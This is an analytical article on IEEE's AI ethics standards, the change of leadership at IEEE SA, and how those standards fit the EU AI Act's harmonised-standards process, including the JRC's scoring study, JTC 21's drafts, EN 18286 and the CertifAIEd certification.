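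Under IEEE 7010, a company consults the people its system affects and tracks their well-being with established indices (IEEE, 2020). It can then improve the product and look for unexpected users or effects. This helps the company decide what to measure after launch, which IEEE 7000 leaves largely open. However, it is hard to tell whether the system caused a change in well-being. If a survey shows that an app's users have become less satisfied with their lives, the cause may be something else, such as losing their jobs. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* describes a group that is continuing this work.

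IEEE's main document on how organisations should govern AI is numbered outside the 7000 series. Project P2863 began in February 2020 under Gary Marchant, and the Standards Board approved the result, another recommended practice, as IEEE 2863-2026 on 4 June 2026. According to IEEE (2026), it gives an organisation's governing body, such as a board of directors, a set of principles to consider and prioritise, and processes for putting them into effect. Case studies show how to apply the processes to particular uses of AI, including when two principles conflict. A bank might face such a conflict if explaining its fraud detection to customers also helped fraudsters.

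IEEE originally planned for the document to specify criteria for safety, transparency, accountability and bias, with steps for auditing, training and compliance. The approved version leaves boards more freedom to choose their priorities. This may suit very different kinds of organisations, but it makes it harder for an outsider to show that a board has ignored the advice.

P7999, a newer, related project numbered in the 7000s and led by Tyler Jaynes, is about building ethics oversight into an organisation's AI projects. Two companion projects cover the qualifications of the people who do this work and the certification of organisations.

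### From Karachalios to Shah

Alpesh Shah succeeded Karachalios as managing director, probably in 2024 or shortly before. IEEE's *The Standards Board (SASB)* lists Shah as the board's secretary for 2024, although other staff can also hold that role. A speaker's biography of Karachalios, written before an event in late 2024, already calls him the former managing director. IEEE (2025) called Shah managing director in a press release on 11 July 2025. How IEEE chose him is unclear, although the executive director, to whom the managing director reports, presumably had a large part in the decision.

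Shah very likely still holds the post. IEEE's 2026 list again shows Shah as secretary, and the page it appears on has entries from as late as June.

Karachalios became a strategic adviser to IEEE's executive director and chair of the Resilient Futures Consortium, an alliance of organisations and individuals that wants to promote standards and policies for dealing with global problems. Its first planned project was on trust in the age of generative AI, with partners including the OECD, UNESCO and IEEE SA. The same speaker's biography says his efforts contributed to laws on children's online data in the UK, California, Maryland and Indonesia. IEEE published a standard on age-appropriate digital services in 2021, but the biography is poor evidence that he influenced those laws.

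Shah's best-documented statement on AI standards comes from the July 2025 release, which announced that IEEE's more than 100 AI-related standards, including the 7000 series, had joined the International AI Standards Exchange. A 2024 report by the United Nations' advisory body on AI prompted this central repository. It should make standards easier for regulators and developers to find, though a listing does not mean that anyone uses them.

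Shah said IEEE SA offers "multiple pathways to achieve consensus while adhering to the WTO principles". The World Trade Organization's principles for international standards include openness, transparency and consensus. They matter to IEEE SA because governments may prefer to base regulations on international standards, or trade rules may require them to. Shah also said that people can apply IEEE SA's work nationally, regionally or internationally.

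This is very different from Karachalios's talk of engineers as a "war machine against society". Shah was promoting IEEE SA as a respected supplier of standards, while Karachalios wanted to make engineers uneasy. But press releases are written to promote, and a few sentences from one about a repository cannot show that Shah cares less about ethics.

The projects show no change of direction under Shah. IEEE published its standards on fail-safe design and emulated empathy in mid-2024, followed by those on bias and privacy terms. These approvals are weak evidence of Shah's approach, because work on all four began under Karachalios. The many new projects are better evidence. The Standards Board authorised P7999 in September 2024 and a follow-up to the fail-safe standard that November. Minutes from IEEE (2025) show that a year later NesCom recommended a modified authorisation for P8000, a project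 on specifying the ethical properties of autonomous systems.

The subjects have changed somewhat. Volunteers are now working on generative and agentic AI in companies (P7022) and on trust between people and robots in homes and schools (P7027). The 2026 recommended practice on emulated empathy covers general-purpose AI that acts as a person's partner. These topics follow the products that companies have begun selling, and volunteers would probably have proposed them under any managing director. A managing director could still favour or neglect the ethics work when allocating staff and money, but the effect would not show in a list of authorised projects for some years.

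## The 7000 series and the standards for the EU AI Act (2021 to 2026)

In 2017 Karachalios told the House of Lords committee that IEEE SA was taking a "soft approach" before a hard one came. Europe's hard approach began with the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. The Act places its heaviest duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. These companies must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, inform users, allow for human oversight, and make their systems accurate and secure. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. IEEE's volunteers had already written about several of these subjects, but that did not give their work any legal standing.

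### Why an IEEE standard is not enough

The Act gives a special status to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests one, a recognised European body writes it, and the Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform with the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which would have to show that the product breaks the law.

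Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can write harmonised standards, so IEEE cannot. A company may still use IEEE 7001 to design its logs, and the logs may well satisfy the Act, but the company would have to demonstrate this itself.

IEEE 7000 could become a European standard indirectly, with little or no rewriting, through ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. They adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022. Under the Vienna Agreement, CEN can take over an ISO text as a European standard, and CENELEC has a similar agreement with IEC.

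Even then, the Commission would have to find that the text matches the Act. The case of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that this is a real obstacle. That standard helps organisations set up a management system for AI, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system in the Act, and requested a new standard instead.

CEN and CENELEC took up IEEE 2089, IEEE's 2021 standard on age-appropriate digital services, as a workshop agreement. Interested parties can agree on such a document without the national votes that a European standard needs, but it cannot become a harmonised standard. This shows that the European bodies are willing to use an IEEE text, but it sets no precedent for a presumption of conformity.

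### The Commission's scientists review the series

In January 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, published *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), a detailed comparison of IEEE's work with the proposed Act. It covers eight documents: four from the 7000 series, a standard on evaluating deep learning, and three sets of criteria for certifying AI systems. IEEE SA supplied the texts, many of which were still drafts.

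Two experts read each document independently, filled in a questionnaire, and then met to agree on a joint assessment. For each requirement of the Act that a document addressed, they gave a score of up to 1, roughly the breadth of coverage multiplied by its depth. Other experts then compared the most promising documents with the work of ISO and IEC.

| Document | Risk management | Data | Record keeping | Transparency | Human oversight | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Quality management |
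|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | 0.56 | 0.25 | – | 0.33 | – | – | – |
| Draft 7001 | – | – | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.38 | – | – |
| Draft 7003 | 0.56 | 0.60 | – | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12 | – |
| IEEE 7010 | 0.38 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.12 |
| Draft 2841 (deep learning) | 0.20 | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Accountability criteria | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Transparency criteria | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
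| Bias criteria | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | – | 0.38 |

A dash means that the experts gave no score because they considered the coverage relatively minor.

Multiplying coverage by depth makes the scores look low. A document that covered three-quarters of an article at three-quarters of the ideal depth would get 0.56, which is what IEEE 7000 received for risk management. Many of the other scores are also products of quarters, so the second decimal place probably suggests more precision than the experts intended. They advise readers not to rely on the numbers alone.

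Soler Garrido and colleagues singled out IEEE 7000, 7001 and 7003 as highly valuable. They liked IEEE 7000 because it gives developers a definite process for a particular product. The nearest ISO and IEC document, ISO/IEC 23894, consists mostly of guidance. It deals with risks to the organisation using AI, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Their main reservation was that IEEE 7000 concentrates on the early stages of design, while the Act requires companies to manage risks for as long as a system is in use. The standard also barely covers AI-specific risks, such as those from training data. It is neutral about which values a company chooses. Although it tells companies to prioritize legal requirements, a company could follow every step and still end up with ethical criteria that miss the risks the Act covers. An assessor would therefore have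 to examine the chosen values as well as the paperwork.

The draft of 7001 got the highest score in the study, 0.75 for record keeping. The experts had found hardly any other standards on what AI systems specifically should log, such as their decisions and internal states. The draft did worst on transparency, its own subject. The Act's article on transparency requires specific items in the instructions for use, whereas 7001 is mostly about explaining a system's behaviour. The draft also has little on how a person can intervene or take control, which limited its score for human oversight.

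The experts doubted that companies could reliably reach the highest levels in 7001, because research on explaining AI decisions was still immature. They added that the Act does not require such explanations for every high-risk system. They also wanted firmer definitions of terms like "detailed" and "appropriate", because two assessors could otherwise grade the same robot differently.

The reviewers recommended the draft of 7003 as a priority reference on bias. It covered the whole life of a system and addressed data that can stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. A related document, ISO/IEC TS 12791, was "little more than an outline" at the time. The reviewers wanted 7003 to cover in more detail how to choose fairness measures and how to tell justified bias from unjustified bias.

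They were less positive about IEEE 7010, because its well-being surveys could reveal broad trends after many people had adopted a system but were less suited to finding faults in a single product.

The assessment of 7001 is probably still accurate, because the reviewers read a draft from October 2021 and the Standards Board approved the standard that December. Their assessment of 7003 is less reliable, because they read a January 2022 draft with unfinished sections and the working group kept working on it for almost three more years. They also compared the standards with the Act as the Commission first proposed it, before Parliament and the member states amended it.

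### What JTC 21 did with the advice

The study was meant for the European standards bodies, especially JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Denmark's standards body runs its secretariat. Sebastian Hallensleben chaired the committee in May 2024 (Hilding and Fischer, 2024, *European AI standardization and the AI Act*). The Commission sent its formal request for standards in May 2023, four months after the study.

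Soler Garrido and colleagues had suggested using material from 7001 and 7003 in a standard on trustworthiness that JTC 21 was planning. They also wanted the committee to consider adopting IEEE 7000, with additions to fit the Act. There is little sign that JTC 21 followed this advice. A data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development in July 2026. It names 22 of the 53, and none is an IEEE text. JTC 21 has its own drafts on the subjects for which the JRC recommended IEEE's work:

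- Risk management, the main use that the JRC saw for IEEE 7000, is the subject of prEN 18228.
- Logging, transparency and human oversight, where 7001 was relevant, are the three parts of prEN 18229.
- Bias, the subject of 7003, has a separate draft, prEN 18283.

These drafts may still borrow ideas from IEEE. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that JTC 21's unfinished projects are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check. IEEE has had a formal liaison with SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC, since before the JRC's study. It is unclear whether IEEE has one with JTC 21.

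Part of the explanation is probably institutional. JTC 21's scope allows it to consider standards from any relevant organisation, but the only examples it gives are ISO/IEC JTC 1 and its subcommittees, such as SC 42. The Joint Research Centre's next brief for standard-writers, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, also presents ISO and IEC as the international source to build on. However, it says their work has a fault, which is that it tends to protect the aims of organisations rather than individuals. IEEE 7000 does not have that fault, so it was the better match on this point despite its weaker institutional link.

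Timing may also have hurt IEEE. ISO and IEC published their document on bias in 2024, while the Standards Board did not approve 7003 until December of that year. By then, IEEE had lost the lead that the JRC had noticed.

But better links would not have guaranteed adoption. In September 2024 ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. If the committee preferred to write its own text even when it could have worked with those bodies, it was unlikely to adopt an IEEE standard unchanged.

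The other committees have also taken up some of the subjects IEEE has worked on. JTC 21 has published EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, whose role somewhat resembles that of the Value Lead in IEEE 7000. SC 42 is working on AI-enhanced nudging, a subject also covered by IEEE's long-delayed P7008. The overlap could reflect IEEE's influence or simply a shared interest in these problems.

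### One finished standard and a later deadline

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025, and the European bodies missed both dates. The JRC's brief attributes the delays to the difficulty of reaching consensus on new projects and their scope. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

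The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it applied from 14 October 2026. It is the only harmonised standard for the Act so far. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, describes the other standards as still in development.

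EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, mainly under Article 17 of the Act. A company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity for its logs, data or human oversight provisions. IEEE's documents scored best in these areas, so companies could still find them useful while waiting for standards on these subjects.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet either. Most were due to start in August 2026, with an extra year for AI inside products that already need outside safety checks under other EU laws. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the standards were late. Most will now start on 2 December 2027, including those for hiring and law enforcement, and the rules for AI inside those products will start on 2 August 2028.

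The Commission cited EN 18286 about eleven weeks after CEN-CENELEC's announcement. If the remaining standards take as long, JTC 21 would have to finish them by mid-September 2027 for the Commission to cite them before the first deadline. Companies would then have almost no time to apply them.

### What a CertifAIEd certificate can prove

IEEE also offers certification through a programme called CertifAIEd, which grew out of the three sets of criteria from 2019 that the JRC reviewed. An assessment starts with an analysis of a product's possible harms and benefits to determine which criteria apply. The company then documents its evidence in a "Case for Ethics". Assessors decide whether the product passes and can also recommend improvements.

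Such a certificate is "compatible" with the AI Act in the sense that a company can have one and also comply with the Act, and can use some of the same evidence for both. The JRC's experts found that the kinds of evidence used for the certificate were in line with the Act's rules on documentation and quality management. For a hiring tool, for instance, records of bias tests could be used for both the certificate and the company's legal file.

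But the certificate does not prove compliance. The experts thought that about half of the accountability criteria did not apply directly to the high-risk requirements or were repetitive, abstract or unspecific. The transparency criteria included instructions such as "be mindful of", which left a lot to the assessor's judgment. All three sets of criteria were weak on data, with a highest score of 0.25. A hiring tool could therefore have good records of who was responsible for it even if nobody had checked closely enough the applications used to train it.

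The experts reviewed the criteria before IEEE released the full certification process, which they expected to fix some of these problems. It cannot fix all of them yet, because to use the criteria for assessing compliance, IEEE would have to select the relevant ones and align them with the harmonised standards, most of which do not exist. Even a well-aligned certificate would not bring a presumption of conformity, which comes only from following a cited standard. "Compatible" is fair if it means useful preparation, but a buyer could easily think it means that the product meets the Act.

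### Standards and fundamental rights

Some critics doubt that technical committees should deal with these questions at all. In the example of the shop that refuses credit to more women than men because women earn less, engineers can measure the difference, but a standards committee has no democratic mandate to decide whether it is acceptable. If the committee sets a limit anyway, the presumption of conformity gives its choice legal weight.

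A related argument came up in a case before the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. The complainant had sent the Commission a lawyer's paper arguing that standard-setting must respect the rule of law, including transparency and the right to participate. The complainant also asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups.

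The standards side replied, in a May 2024 issue of ETUC's newsletter, that it aims to develop standards *for* fundamental rights, not to standardise the rights themselves. On this view, a standard would set out how the shop should compare its refusals, record the reasons and consult the people affected, and the law would still determine whether the result is acceptable. The presumption of conformity is also rebuttable, and the Commission reviews each standard before citing it.

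This distinction works well for logs and records. It is harder to maintain for bias, because the JRC wants standards to give clear criteria that an assessor can verify. A committee that sets a threshold for bias partly answers the legal question, but if it leaves the threshold to the company, as IEEE 7000 does, compliance proves little about anyone's rights. The most defensible approach is probably for a standard to be strict about the evidence and let legislators and courts decide what is acceptable, with the presumption of conformity covering only the evidence.

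The reply also depends on who takes part. The Commission's request requires measures to include small companies and civil society, and JTC 21's partner organisations include ANEC for consumers and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. But the public cannot judge how much influence these groups have without knowing who the other experts work for. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).
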